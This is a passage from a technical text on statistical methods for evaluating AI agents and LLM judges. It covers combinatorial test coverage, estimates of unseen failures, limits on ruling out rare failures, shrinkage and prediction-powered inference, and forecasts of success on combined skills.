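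Four tools have 16 possible on/off configurations, but these five tests have 100% two-way coverage. For any two tools, the tests include both on, both off, and each on without the other. Three-way coverage is only 62.5% because no test turns on exactly two of any three tools.

The saving grows quickly with the number of tools. Twenty tools that can each be on or off have 1,048,576 configurations but only 190 pairs. Each pair has four settings, and eight tests can cover all 760. The largest number of tools for which N tests can cover every pair setting is the number of ways to choose N/2 (rounded up) items from N − 1, which is 15 for seven tests and 35 for eight.

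One of the eight tests has all 20 tools on. Each tool is also on in exactly three of the other seven tests, with a different set of three for each tool. There are 35 such sets, which is more than enough for 20 tools. Any two tools are both on in the test with every tool on. Because their sets of three differ, each tool is also on in some test where the other is off. The two sets cover at most six of the seven tests, so both tools are off in at least one.

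These tests turn on many tools at once. That works if "on" means the agent has access to the tool, but if it means the task requires the tool, someone has to write a task that needs all 20. Suppose instead that every task requires exactly three tools. Each tool has to be paired with 19 others, and each task pairs it with only two, so it must appear in at least ten tasks. Covering every pair then takes at least 67 tasks, still far fewer than the 1,140 possible sets of three.

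Some settings can't occur together, so the tests have to avoid combining them. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One rule excludes two of its 36 configurations, and nine tests cover every valid pair of settings in the other 34. Rules like this make it computationally hard to find the smallest set of tests, but Serra and colleagues offer a fast approximate method that often finds it.

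If a pair of settings always causes a failure, a covering array will trigger it, and the evaluator will find it if the judge recognises it. But language models often fail only some of the time. If an agent fails on 30% of runs when it has both a calendar and an inbox, and only one test turns on both, that test has a 70% chance of passing. Repeating each test several times makes the failure more likely to appear.

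A covering array also doesn't give a failure rate, because its tests aren't a random sample. An agent that fails whenever exactly two of the calendar, inbox and database tools are on would fail on 6 of the 16 configurations (37.5%) but pass all five tests in the table. Even if the eight tests for 20 tools were random draws and the agent passed them all, the zero-error calculation would give an upper limit of about 31% on the failure rate.

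### Do failures usually involve few factors?

Between 1999 and 2004, Rick Kuhn and others at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how many factors it takes to trigger a software failure. As Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) summarise the results, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. They call this the *interaction rule*. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a program that fails only when the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2.

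According to Qin and colleagues, this research found that two-way tests could detect over 70% of faults and three-way tests about 90%. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that in thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all failures involved six factors or fewer. NIST therefore recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations of settings when the stakes justify it, but warns that even this can't guarantee finding every defect.

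An early NIST page, which drew on six studies, called the evidence "certainly not conclusive", and in one of those studies the researchers had planted the errors. Failure reports also include only failures that someone noticed. A fault that needs ten on/off factors in particular settings affects one configuration in 1,024, so users may never encounter it. Developers, however, usually find the simplest faults before release, which biases the reports in the other direction, toward more complicated faults.

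The rule also has a plausible explanation in ordinary software. Programmers tend to write conditions that check one or two variables at a time, so a mistake in a condition usually depends on few variables. A neural network has no such list of conditions, and its output can depend on the whole input at once, so the rule needs separate evidence for AI systems.

Some encouraging evidence comes from *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), which measured how accurate image and text classifiers remained when their inputs changed, for example in blur, contrast or scale. Three kinds of change at five strengths each give 90 ways to apply one or two changes and 125 ways to apply all three. The method tests one or two changes at a time, then trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the results to predict accuracy under three or four.

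On five classification tasks, the predictions were off by less than 7% in aggregate and needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier. So interactions among only a few factors at a time largely accounted for average accuracy. But errors on individual combinations can partly cancel in an average over many tests, and an accurate average doesn't show which inputs will fail.

### M3-Test: checking the combinations that others skip

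Finding out what a reduced set of tests misses requires running the full set. Wan and Wang did this in *M3-Test* (November 2026), a study of models that answer questions about photographs. For 1,500 questions, they changed the photographs in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) at four strengths each. They also changed the wording in five ways, such as typing errors and odd spacing, again at four strengths. Two people checked 300 altered questions and found the meaning preserved in all of them.

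Each question therefore has one original version, 20 versions with only the photograph changed, 20 with only the text changed, and 400 with both changed. Four small open models answered every version, producing 2.6 million responses. A program accepted answers that exactly matched a reference, and a small language model judged the rest.

Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both in the original and in all 40 versions with a single change, and Qwen3-VL answered 658. Each of these questions also had 400 versions with both changes. The models failed only 0.51% and 0.42% of those versions, respectively, but 28.7% and 25.8% of the questions had at least one failure. The affected questions failed in about seven of their 400 versions on average.

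In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few character errors typical of scanning software. It answered "Brown" when both changes were made together. On this question, the model answered correctly under all 40 single changes and all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, but incorrectly under four milder combinations.

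This wasn't unusual. Among the questions that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed on at least one other combination. Testing the 100 combinations in which both changes had the same strength reduced those figures only to 8.1% and 7.1%. The strongest changes aren't always the hardest, so testing only those misses many failures.

The table compares ways to choose 25 combinations, by the share of affected questions that they found.

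| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Two-way covering array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which the other three models often failed | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays treated the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength as four factors. If a question always failed under some pair of settings, such as blur and typing errors at any strengths, all 64 arrays would have detected it. But the least successful array detected only 41% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 47% for Qwen3-VL, so for more than half of the affected questions for both models, no pair of settings was enough to cause a failure.

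However, the number of factors a failure involves depends on how the tester defines the factors. If they are "which of the 20 altered photographs" and "which of the 20 altered wordings", every failure in the study involves just two factors, but covering all pairs takes all 400 tests. If the tester defines four factors instead, 25 tests cover all pairs, but many failures depend on three or four factors. The interaction rule helps only if failures involve few factors and each factor has few settings.

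Random variation doesn't seem to explain the results. When Wan and Wang reran every failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% recurred, and around 95% or more of the affected questions failed again at least once. The judge was less reliable. The researchers reviewed 71 failures by hand and confirmed 57 (80%) as valid after resolving disputes about synonyms, references and format.

In a rerun of a matched set of passes, 0.27% failed for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.64% for Qwen3-VL. If those rates held across all 400 combinations, a second full run would add between one and three new failures per question. The matched passes may be more likely than most to fail when rerun, but the true share of affected questions could still be higher than the study found.

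The "full" set also includes only the chosen kinds of change. When Wan and Wang kept three of the five kinds of image change and three of the five kinds of text change, the smaller set exposed on average about three fifths of the affected Qwen questions. Adding a sixth kind of each might well expose more. The models had at most eight billion parameters, so larger ones may fail less often, but the comparison of ways to choose tests is useful regardless of the exact failure rates.

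Other models' failures were the best guide in this study. The models tended to fail on similar combinations, so an evaluator who has already tested several models can use those results to choose tests for the next one. Collecting the results just for this purpose would take 327,000 to 420,000 calls to the other models.

### Skill Coverage

Tan and colleagues apply the idea of coverage to an agent's instructions. Their metric, *Skill Coverage*, is the share of rules in a skill file that apply in at least one reviewed run. They write each rule as a condition and a required behaviour, so the rule about Excel formulas applies only when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet.

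If the agent never adds such values, the run doesn't cover the rule. If the agent calculates them elsewhere and pastes them in, it breaks the rule, but the run still covers it, because the metric measures how much the tests exercised, not how well the agent did.

A benchmark score combines task completion and rule coverage, which can vary separately. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 53% of the SkillsBench tasks and covered 44% of the rules. OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 33% of the tasks but also covered 44% of the rules. Successful runs covered about ten percentage points more of the rules than failed runs on average, but they still left a large share untested.

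Evaluators can use a low Skill Coverage figure to see where to add tasks. A high figure would be weaker evidence than it might seem, because Skill Coverage is one-way coverage, which considers each rule separately. An agent could follow every rule in some run and still fail whenever two particular rules apply together. The skill files contain 4,283 distinct rules, an average of about 21 per file, and 21 rules form 210 pairs. Measuring coverage of pairs would help to detect such failures, though many pairs might never arise in a sensible task.

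### The chance of a new kind of failure

Measuring coverage requires a list of things to cover, and evaluators often don't know in advance how an agent might fail. They can still estimate the chance that the next case will show a new kind of failure by using the *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases.

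Suppose an agent fails on 18 of 200 randomly chosen tasks. Eight failures come from misreading a date, four come from using an expired login, and the other six each have a cause that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next task produces a new kind of failure is therefore 6/200, or about 3%. Since the overall failure rate is 9%, about a third of future failures would be of a new kind.

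The reasoning is simple. If one kind of failure has probability p on each task, the chance that n tasks all miss it and the next task shows it is p(1 − p)^n. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected chance of a new kind:

chance of a new kind = Σ p(1 − p)^n

Suppose the evaluator runs n + 1 tasks. The chance that a kind appears exactly once is (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n, because it could appear on any of the n + 1 tasks. So the expected number of kinds that appear once, divided by n + 1, equals the expected chance of a new kind on the last task. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, uses this identity and notes that dividing by n after n tasks estimates the chance one task earlier. With 200 tasks, the chance one task earlier is almost the same.

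The 3% estimate is rough because it is based on only six failures, and its standard error is about 1.2 points. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of failures have much wider margins. The one that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes has a margin of at least 15 points for 200 cases at 95% confidence. The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain unseen. The 3% could come from ten kinds that each affect 0.3% of tasks or from 3,000 that each affect 0.001%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate the number of unseen items, relying mainly on the items that appeared once or twice.

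The calculation requires the tested tasks to be independent random draws from the same distribution as the future tasks. If they are, it also covers untested combinations, each in proportion to how often it will occur. It doesn't work for a covering array, because the tester designed those tests to differ from each other.

The estimate also depends on how the evaluator groups failures. If each of the 18 failures counts as its own kind, the estimate rises to 9%. If they all count as one kind, "the agent made a mistake", it falls to zero. The grouping should reflect what the evaluator will do with the result. For example, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place wouldn't prevent it.

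Developers also want to keep testing until the chance of a new failure is low enough, which again risks stopping at a lucky result. Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating an upper bound on this chance that has, say, a 95% probability of holding throughout testing, so developers can stop at any time. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, their bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound with a standard correction for repeated checks. They also extend the method to tasks drawn from a different but known distribution and to imperfect automated labels.

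### Why tests can't rule out rare failures

The chance of failure on the next task can be low even when many configurations fail, or when nobody knows which ones do. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves that this problem is unavoidable without further assumptions.

Their theorem concerns a system with n on/off inputs and an evaluator who wants to count the failing configurations to within M. The evaluator can run T tests and choose each one after seeing the earlier results. If

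T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2)

then no method can succeed with a probability of at least two thirds on every system. This remains true even if the evaluator knows that the system is fairly simple, in the sense that a number of logic gates proportional to n is enough to build it.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know, to within M = 50, how many configurations of 20 tools make an agent fail. The configurations can be numbered from 0 to 1,048,575 by reading the tools' on/off settings as binary digits. Suppose also that one agent never fails, while another fails on a block of 101 consecutive configurations that starts at a random place.

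Each test has about a 101 in 1,048,576 chance of landing in the block. With 2,595 tests, the chance that at least one does is at most the sum of these chances, or about 25%. So there is at least about a 75% chance that every test passes, as it would for the agent that never fails.

Choosing tests adaptively doesn't help, because an evaluator who has seen only passes knows only where the block isn't. The evaluator must then give a single estimate of the number of failures. An estimate of 50 or less is off by more than 50 for the agent with 101 failures, and a higher one is off by more than 50 for the agent with none. If each agent is equally likely, the evaluator is wrong at least 37.5% of the time, more than the one third the theorem allows.

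The agent with the block is simple. It only has to check whether the configuration's number lies between two limits, and 20 binary digits are enough to specify where the block starts. An evaluator can therefore run far more tests than the number of binary digits needed to describe the fault and still not find it.

Random sampling is still useful. If 2,595 random tests all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.12%. The true rate for the agent with the block is 0.01%, so the limit is correct, and for many purposes that is enough. But 0.12% of 1,048,576 configurations is about 1,210, so the sample is consistent with any number of failures from zero to roughly 1,210, and it doesn't show where they are. Finding at least one of the 101 failures with 95% probability would take about 31,000 random tests. The same paper also has positive results for average performance, including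 some that cover many different environments at once.

The theorem allows blocks like the one in the proof because it doesn't assume the interaction rule. If the rule held for AI agents, such blocks wouldn't occur. A failure that two tools cause together affects a quarter of all configurations. One that requires six tools in particular settings affects one configuration in 64, and 191 tests drawn evenly from all configurations would find it with 95% probability. A failure of this kind can affect 101 configurations or fewer only if it depends on at least 14 tools.

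Structure can also help when failures depend on more than a few factors. Wu and colleagues give the example of *parity*, where a system fails whenever an odd number of inputs from some unknown set are on. Suppose the set contains seven of the 20 tools. Switching any one of the seven on or off always changes whether the system fails, so if we pair configurations that differ only in that tool, exactly one in each pair fails. The system therefore fails on exactly half of all configurations, whichever tools are in the set, and the chance that ten random tests all pass is 1 in 1,024.

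An evaluator who knows that any failure must follow a parity rule can do even better with 20 tests, each turning on a single tool. The system fails a test exactly when that tool is in the set. If all 20 tests pass, the set is empty and the system succeeds on all 1,048,576 configurations. The tests prove this only because the evaluator already knew the form of the rule. Nobody has shown that language models' failures follow such a simple form, and the results of M3-Test suggest that at least some don't.

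### Using a covering array and a random sample together

Covering arrays and random samples have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. The eight-test array for 20 tools is a poor guide to the failure rate, as parity rules show. There are 1,048,576 possible parity rules, including the one under which the agent never fails. Each passed test rules out at most half of the remaining rules, so at least 4,096 are left after eight passes. Under all but one of these, the agent fails on half of all configurations, which a random sample would quickly detect.

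Random samples can miss combinations of rare settings. A sample should normally reflect how people use the system, and people use some tools much less than others. Suppose two tools each appear in 2% of tasks, independently. Both appear in only 0.04% of tasks, so a random sample of 192 tasks has about a 7% chance of including the pair, while a covering array always includes it. If evaluators instead draw tests evenly from all configurations, even 34 tests would probably include every setting of every pair, and a separate covering array would add little to a large sample.

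With 200 tests, an evaluator could therefore use eight for the array and draw the other 192 at random from expected use. If all 192 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%, almost the same as with 200 random tests. If each task has to require exactly three tools, the array takes at least 67 tests. The limit then rises to 2.2%, assuming the remaining 133 all pass. Whether the larger array is worthwhile depends on how harmful a failure on a rare pair would be.

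The evaluator should calculate the failure rate from the random tests alone, because they chose the combinations in the covering array deliberately. If results from earlier models are available, the evaluator should use some of the tests outside the random sample on combinations that those models failed. In M3-Test, such combinations revealed far more failures than covering arrays did. If the developers change the agent to fix a failure from the random sample, they need a new random sample to estimate the changed agent's failure rate.

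## What can be said about one combination with few validated cases?

A company that wants an agent to use a calendar, an inbox and a customer database together needs to know how often the judge is wrong on that combination. A validation sample spread over all 1,140 sets of three tools may contain only four cases of it, or none. If the judge is wrong on one of the four, the estimated error rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 70%.

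Estimating one combination's error rate to within ten percentage points takes up to 96 validated cases, so doing this separately for all 1,140 combinations would take up to about 109,000. Wu and colleagues, who proved that tests can't rule out rare failures, also prove that the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations if nothing connects them. They consider m *environments*, each a distribution of test cases, and show that any method needs on the order of m/ε² tests in the worst case to estimate a model's average error in every environment to within ε.

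The proof uses environments that contain one question each. The model fails each question with a probability slightly above or slightly below one half, and a separate coin toss for each question decides which. Results on one question therefore give no information about the others, and it takes on the order of 1/ε² runs per question to tell whether the probability is above or below one half. Estimating only the highest error rate takes the same order of tests as estimating all of them, because any environment could have the highest rate.

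### When one test counts towards several estimates

Fewer tests are enough when the environments overlap. The evaluator can draw every case from one shared distribution, q, and use inverse weighting to turn the results into an estimate for each environment. This works well if q resembles all the environments, and badly if some cases need very large weights. For an environment p, the *χ² divergence* measures the mismatch:

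χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(z)²/q(z) − 1

The sum is over all test cases z, and the divergence is zero when p and q are identical. The *χ²-radius*, V, is the largest divergence across environments when the evaluator chooses q to minimize that maximum. Wu and colleagues prove that on the order of (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε² tests are enough for all m estimates to be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ.

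The table applies this to 20 tools and tasks that need exactly three of them. The last column gives the number of random cases needed for each estimate, taken separately, to be within about ten points of the true value with 95% confidence.

| Error rate to estimate | Number of estimates | 1 + V | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for each tool | 20 | 6.7 | 640 |
| Average for each pair of tools | 190 | 63 | 6,080 |
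| Each set of three tools | 1,140 | 1,140 | 109,440 |

Each case involves three tools and three pairs of tools, so it counts towards three estimates in each of the first two rows, which cuts the number of cases needed to a third. But it belongs to only one set of three tools, so the number needed in the last row stays the same.

If all 1,140 estimates have to be within ten points at once, each set needs about 420 cases instead of 96. This increase is the reason for the logarithm in the formula. Wu and colleagues prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable even when V is small. They can't prove that the number of cases needed always grows with V, because a large divergence can come from cases that barely affect the error rate. Suppose 1% of a customer's tasks are of a kind that makes up one in a million cases in q. Those tasks alone raise the divergence to about 100, although leaving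 them out would change the customer's error rate by at most one point.

Combinations that both include a calendar have no test cases in common, so the overlap doesn't reduce the number of validated cases needed to estimate each one's error rate. To use fewer, the evaluator has to assume that the judge makes similar errors on similar combinations.

### Shrinkage

Survey statisticians have the same problem when a national survey includes only a few people from each small town. In *small area estimation*, they combine each town's results with a prediction based on similar towns. This moves the noisy local figure towards the prediction, an adjustment called *shrinkage*.

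Suppose similar combinations suggest that the judge is wrong 5% of the time, and the evaluator gives this prediction the weight of 40 cases, as if 2 errors had already been seen in 40. If the judge is wrong on one of four new cases, the total becomes 3 errors in 44. The estimate rises to 6.8%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 16%, whereas the four new cases alone would give 25%. With 25 errors in 100 new cases, the new cases would count for more, and the estimate would be 27/140, or 19%.

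The right weight for the prediction depends on how much the true error rates differ between combinations. A weight of 40 cases is right if those rates have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. If the standard deviation were ten points, the prediction would deserve the weight of fewer than four cases, and one error in four validated cases would give an estimate of about 15%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed spread. *Imprecise probability* uses a range of distributions instead of assuming a single one, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines it with shrinkage. In this example, weights from 4 to 40 give estimates from 15% down to 7%.

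Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested how much shrinkage helps when evaluators estimate a language model's accuracy on narrow topics. Their formula is

estimate = w × local rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate, where w = A/(A + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the local rate due to sampling, and A is the average squared gap between the true rates and the predictions. A is estimated from the data, an approach known as *empirical Bayes*. With no errors in four cases, the usual variance estimate is again zero, so the formula gives the prediction no weight and the estimated error rate is 0%. Adding up counts avoids this problem and gives 2/44, or 4.5%.

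Fogliato and colleagues estimated the accuracy of four small open models from small samples of multiple-choice benchmark questions, then compared the estimates with the models' accuracy on all the questions. On average, shrinkage had a mean squared error 30% lower than the local rates and 20% lower than the predictions alone. With ten questions per topic, the typical reduction compared with the local rates was 19%, so shrinkage with ten questions was about as accurate as the local rates would be with twelve.

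That is a much smaller gain than in the example, where four cases became the equivalent of 44. The features Fogliato and colleagues used to describe each topic explained little of the difference in accuracy. Before giving a prediction the weight of 40 cases, an evaluator should therefore check whether the error rates of combinations with many labels can be predicted from the other combinations.

### Effects for skills, pairs and k

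Averaging over "similar combinations" leaves open which ones are similar. A *hierarchical model* estimates this from the data by giving each skill, each pair of skills and each value of k its own effect. For a combination c, it could take the form

log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = a + b_k + Σ u_i + Σ v_ij + e_c

where p_c is the judge's error rate, a is a baseline, b_k is the effect of k, u_i is the effect of skill i, v_ij is the effect of having skills i and j together, and e_c is whatever is peculiar to the combination. The sums cover all the skills and pairs in c. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so effects that add in the formula multiply the odds of an error.

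Suppose the baseline error rate for three tools is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If the judge often misreads calendar entries, including the calendar might double the odds to 2 to 19, or 9.5%. If the judge also tends to confuse meeting times with email times, having both the calendar and the inbox might double the odds again, to 4 to 19, or 17%. The model would give this estimate for the combination of calendar, inbox and database even if none of its cases had been validated.

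The model assumes that the effects in each group follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the curve's width. If the tools seem to differ only by chance, the estimated width is small and all the tool effects shrink towards zero. This is *partial pooling*, a compromise between treating all the combinations as identical and treating each as unrelated to the rest. It is especially useful when some combinations have many more cases than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses it for this reason in evaluations that stop testing a question early if the AI model's answers are consistent.

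The data may support only part of the model. If 400 random cases each use three of 20 tools, every tool appears in about 60 cases and every pair in about six, while most sets of three don't appear at all. If the judge errs 5% of the time, 60 cases contain about three errors, so even the estimates of tool effects will be rough. The estimated pair effects will stay close to zero unless a few are very large. Correcting scores also requires separate models for sensitivity and specificity, which divides the data further.

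*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tests such models on a benchmark for agents. As the amount of data varied, the estimated effect of more reasoning changed only a quarter as much as it did under a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. But an estimate that stays close to the average will be stable even when the average is wrong.

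### What shrinkage does to an unusual combination

Suppose the judge is wrong 25% of the time on one combination, while the estimate from similar combinations is still 5%, with the weight of 40 cases. Four validated cases from this combination will contain one error on average, so the typical combined estimate is 6.8%, which is 18 points too low. With 40 validated cases, the typical estimate is 15%, still 10 points too low.

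If a combination's true error rate is 25%, the 95% interval from four local cases will include that rate only if the judge is wrong on all four, which happens 0.4% of the time. The calculation assumes that only about one combination in 5,000 has an error rate above 25%, so it attributes early errors to chance.

Shrinkage can still give good intervals on average. Fogliato and colleagues found that their intervals were about 20% narrower than ordinary ones and usually contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, averaged over all the topics. They warn that the guarantee applies only to this average. If 1,100 of 1,140 intervals contain the true accuracy, average coverage is above 95%, but the 40 that miss it could be for the combinations on which the judge is worst.

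Shrinkage is therefore reasonable for filling in a large table of error rates, but poor for deciding whether to approve a particular combination that could do serious harm. For that decision, the evaluator should label more cases from that combination and report the unshrunk rate next to the shrunk one.

### Learning how to read the judge's scores

Evaluators can also use other combinations without assuming that the target combination resembles them. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses the other combinations only to learn what the judge's scores mean, then corrects the result with labels from the target. Here, the quantity to estimate is the model's success rate on the target combination.

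Suppose the judge gives each output 0, ½ or 1. The evaluator first uses all the other combinations to find how often outputs with each mark truly succeed. The target combination has 1,000 outputs, and a random 40 of them have reference labels.

| Judge's mark | Success rate on other combinations | Target outputs | Labelled target outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 300 | 10 |
| ½ | 10% | 300 | 12 |
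| 1 | 90% | 400 | 18 |

The evaluator next replaces every mark in the target with the success rate from the table, which gives an average of 40.5% over the 1,000 outputs. Finally, the evaluator checks these predictions against the local labels. For the 40 labelled outputs, the predicted average is 44.75%, but only 16 (40%) truly succeeded. The predictions were 4.75 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 40.5 − 4.75 = 35.75%.

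This is prediction-powered inference (PPI) with translated judge scores. Emmenegger and colleagues usually translate the scores with *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the judge's score rises.

The estimate stays valid even if the other combinations are misleading. Suppose the curve's predictions average ten points too high across all 1,000 outputs from the target combination. On average, the predictions for the labelled outputs are too high by the same amount, so the correction removes the error. A bad curve widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. The correction works only if the local labels come from a random sample and the evaluator fits the curve without them. Subtracting the judge's average error on the other combinations instead would bring back the bias of a pooled correction.

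### Why a straight line gains nothing

Tuned PPI already multiplies the judge's scores by the best factor for the target. If the other combinations show only that every score should be, say, halved and raised by 0.1, the tuning cancels the halving and the subtraction cancels the 0.1. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that such a linear translation does not improve on tuned PPI once there are enough labels to estimate the factor well. The table shows a gain because the relationship is curved. A mark of ½ means a 10% chance of success, whereas a straight line from 5% to 90% would put it at 47.5%.

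If the table's success rates also hold for the target, 40 labels alone give a 95% interval of about ±15 points. Tuned PPI reduces this to ±10 points, and the curve reduces it to ±9. With only four labels, the curve would still leave an interval of about ±44 points, so the method can't make up for a very small local sample.

The theorem implies that when a judge only passes or fails outputs, other combinations can't improve on tuned PPI in large samples, because with only two possible verdicts, a straight line always fits the relationship exactly. They could help if the judge gave graded scores or if the translation used something else about each output, such as its length. With few labels, a linear translation might still help, because it supplies a factor that the evaluator would otherwise have to estimate from those labels.

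### What the experiments found

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on answers that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave to 186 questions about the 2024 US presidential election. They studied whether the answers changed when users mentioned their race or party. They estimated 72 quantities, each the average similarity in meaning between one model's answers to two versions of the questions, such as one from a Democrat and one from a Republican.

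In the first test, GPT-5-mini's similarity scores served as the truth and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the true averages were known. The curve from the other 71 comparisons gave the lowest errors and the narrowest intervals, ahead of tuned PPI. But with few labels, the intervals from every tuned method contained the truth too rarely, because these methods used the same labels to choose the factor and to estimate the remaining error. Fixing the factor at 1 improved coverage and barely changed the accuracy of the estimates that used the curve.

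The researchers then collected human labels for 40 pairs of answers in each comparison. Five people rated nearly every pair, for about 14,400 ratings. GPT-5-mini was the judge. The curve again gave narrower intervals than ordinary PPI. This is weaker evidence than the first test because the researchers couldn't check coverage without knowing the true human averages for all the answers. They also fixed the factor at 1 for every method, so part of the gain may come from a simple rescaling that tuned PPI would also have found.

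The benefit also depends on how similar the comparisons are. In simulations where the relationship between judge and truth varied widely across comparisons, the curve from other comparisons worked poorly. A version that mixed it with a curve from the target's own labels did better but needed more labels to work well.

Neither version can give an estimate for a combination with no local labels. Shrinkage can, but its estimate is only as good as the model behind it. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) uses both ideas. Its method corrects each estimate with its own labels through PPI, then shrinks it towards the judge's average score for the same problem. It chooses the amount of shrinkage that minimises the estimated average error over all the problems. This can improve a table of scores as a whole, but it gives up the separate guarantee for each entry.

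### False alarms among many combinations

If an evaluator has only a few labels for each of many combinations and looks for the ones where the judge does worst, some will look bad by chance. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time on each of 200 combinations, and each has 20 labelled cases. The chance of four or more errors on any one combination is 1.6%, so about three of the 200 will appear to have an error rate of at least 20%, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will.

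The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons, so 5% becomes 0.025% for each of the 200. The evaluator then flags a combination only if it has at least seven errors in 20 cases. This prevents nearly all false alarms but misses most real problems. If the judge's true error rate on a combination is 25%, the chance of flagging it falls from 77% with the four-error rule to 21%. A less strict option is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged combinations that are false alarms.

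When more labels can be collected, it is usually better to flag combinations with the loose rule and then draw new cases only for those. In the example, 100 new cases for each of the three false alarms would take about 300 labels, compared with the 4,000 already collected. Only the new cases should count towards the flagged combinations' error rates, because the old ones were used to choose which combinations to flag.

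Luettgau and colleagues say that hierarchical models need no such correction because they estimate all the effects together. This is partly true. If all 200 combinations have the same error rate, a good model will find little variation between them and pull its estimates for the three false alarms back to about 5%.

Bell, Holman and Jones (2019), in *Using shrinkage in multilevel models to understand intersectionality*, examine the same claim in social research, where the combinations are of characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, and argue that it depends on assumptions that are likely to fail. A few real outliers are enough to distort the estimates for other combinations. Suppose the judge is wrong 45% of the time on ten of the 200 combinations and 5% of the time on the rest. The true rates then vary so much that the average should get the weight of fewer than eight cases. An ordinary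 combination that happens to have four errors in 20 gets an estimate of 16%, more than three times its true rate. Including effects for individual skills would help if the ten outliers all involved the same tool, because the model could attribute the extra errors to that tool and shrink the other combinations more strongly.

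## How well do results on single skills predict combinations?

Hierarchical models estimate a judge's error rate on a combination of skills from its errors on related combinations. Evaluators need a similar way to estimate an AI's success rate on an untested combination. They usually have results for single skills already, so forecasts based on those results take the least extra work.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks that need only a calendar, 80% of tasks that need only an inbox and 70% of tasks that need only a database. The *product rule* multiplies the three rates and forecasts 50% for tasks that need all three. The *weakest-skill rule* takes the lowest rate and forecasts 70%.

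Both rules assume no *interference*, meaning that the agent is as good at each skill in combination as it is alone. They differ on *dependence*, which is whether the agent's failures tend to fall on the same tasks. The product rule assumes that success with one tool is independent of success with another. The weakest-skill rule assumes complete overlap, so the agent never fails with the calendar or the inbox on a task where it succeeds with the database.

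At the other extreme, the failures never coincide. The agent then fails on 10% + 20% + 30% = 60% of the tasks and succeeds on 40%. If p_i is the success rate on skill i alone and there is no interference, then

1 − Σ(1 − p_i) ≤ joint success rate ≤ the smallest p_i

Dependence alone can put the joint rate anywhere from 40% to 70%. A rate below 40% means that the skills interfere or that the combined tasks are harder in some other way.

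Some dependence is likely because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent's success rate on each of three skills is 95% on easy tasks and 65% on hard ones. Each skill then has an average success rate of 80%, and the product rule gives a joint rate of 51%. But if the skills fail independently within each task, the actual joint rate is 86% on easy tasks and 27% on hard ones, or 57% overall.

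A third predictor is a *logistic model* of the same form as the earlier model of judge error, with effects for k, for each skill and for each pair of skills. The effect of a pair, called an *interaction*, can represent interference, dependence or both. For example, if needing the calendar and the inbox together halves the odds of success, a forecast of 50% falls to 33%. But evaluators can estimate an interaction only from tests that require both skills.

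### Is dependence or interference the bigger problem?

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compares several predictors. The earlier comparison between a program and a judge on answers to ten instructions comes from its benchmark. The benchmark has 216 writing tasks with one to ten added instructions, such as including a certain word, and 500 coding problems with one to six style rules. Programs check every instruction.

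The researchers predicted how often six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would follow all the instructions at once. The table shows the average size of their errors in percentage points.

| Predictor | Writing, 5 instructions | Writing, 10 instructions | Coding, 3 rules | Coding, 6 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of success rates measured alone | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
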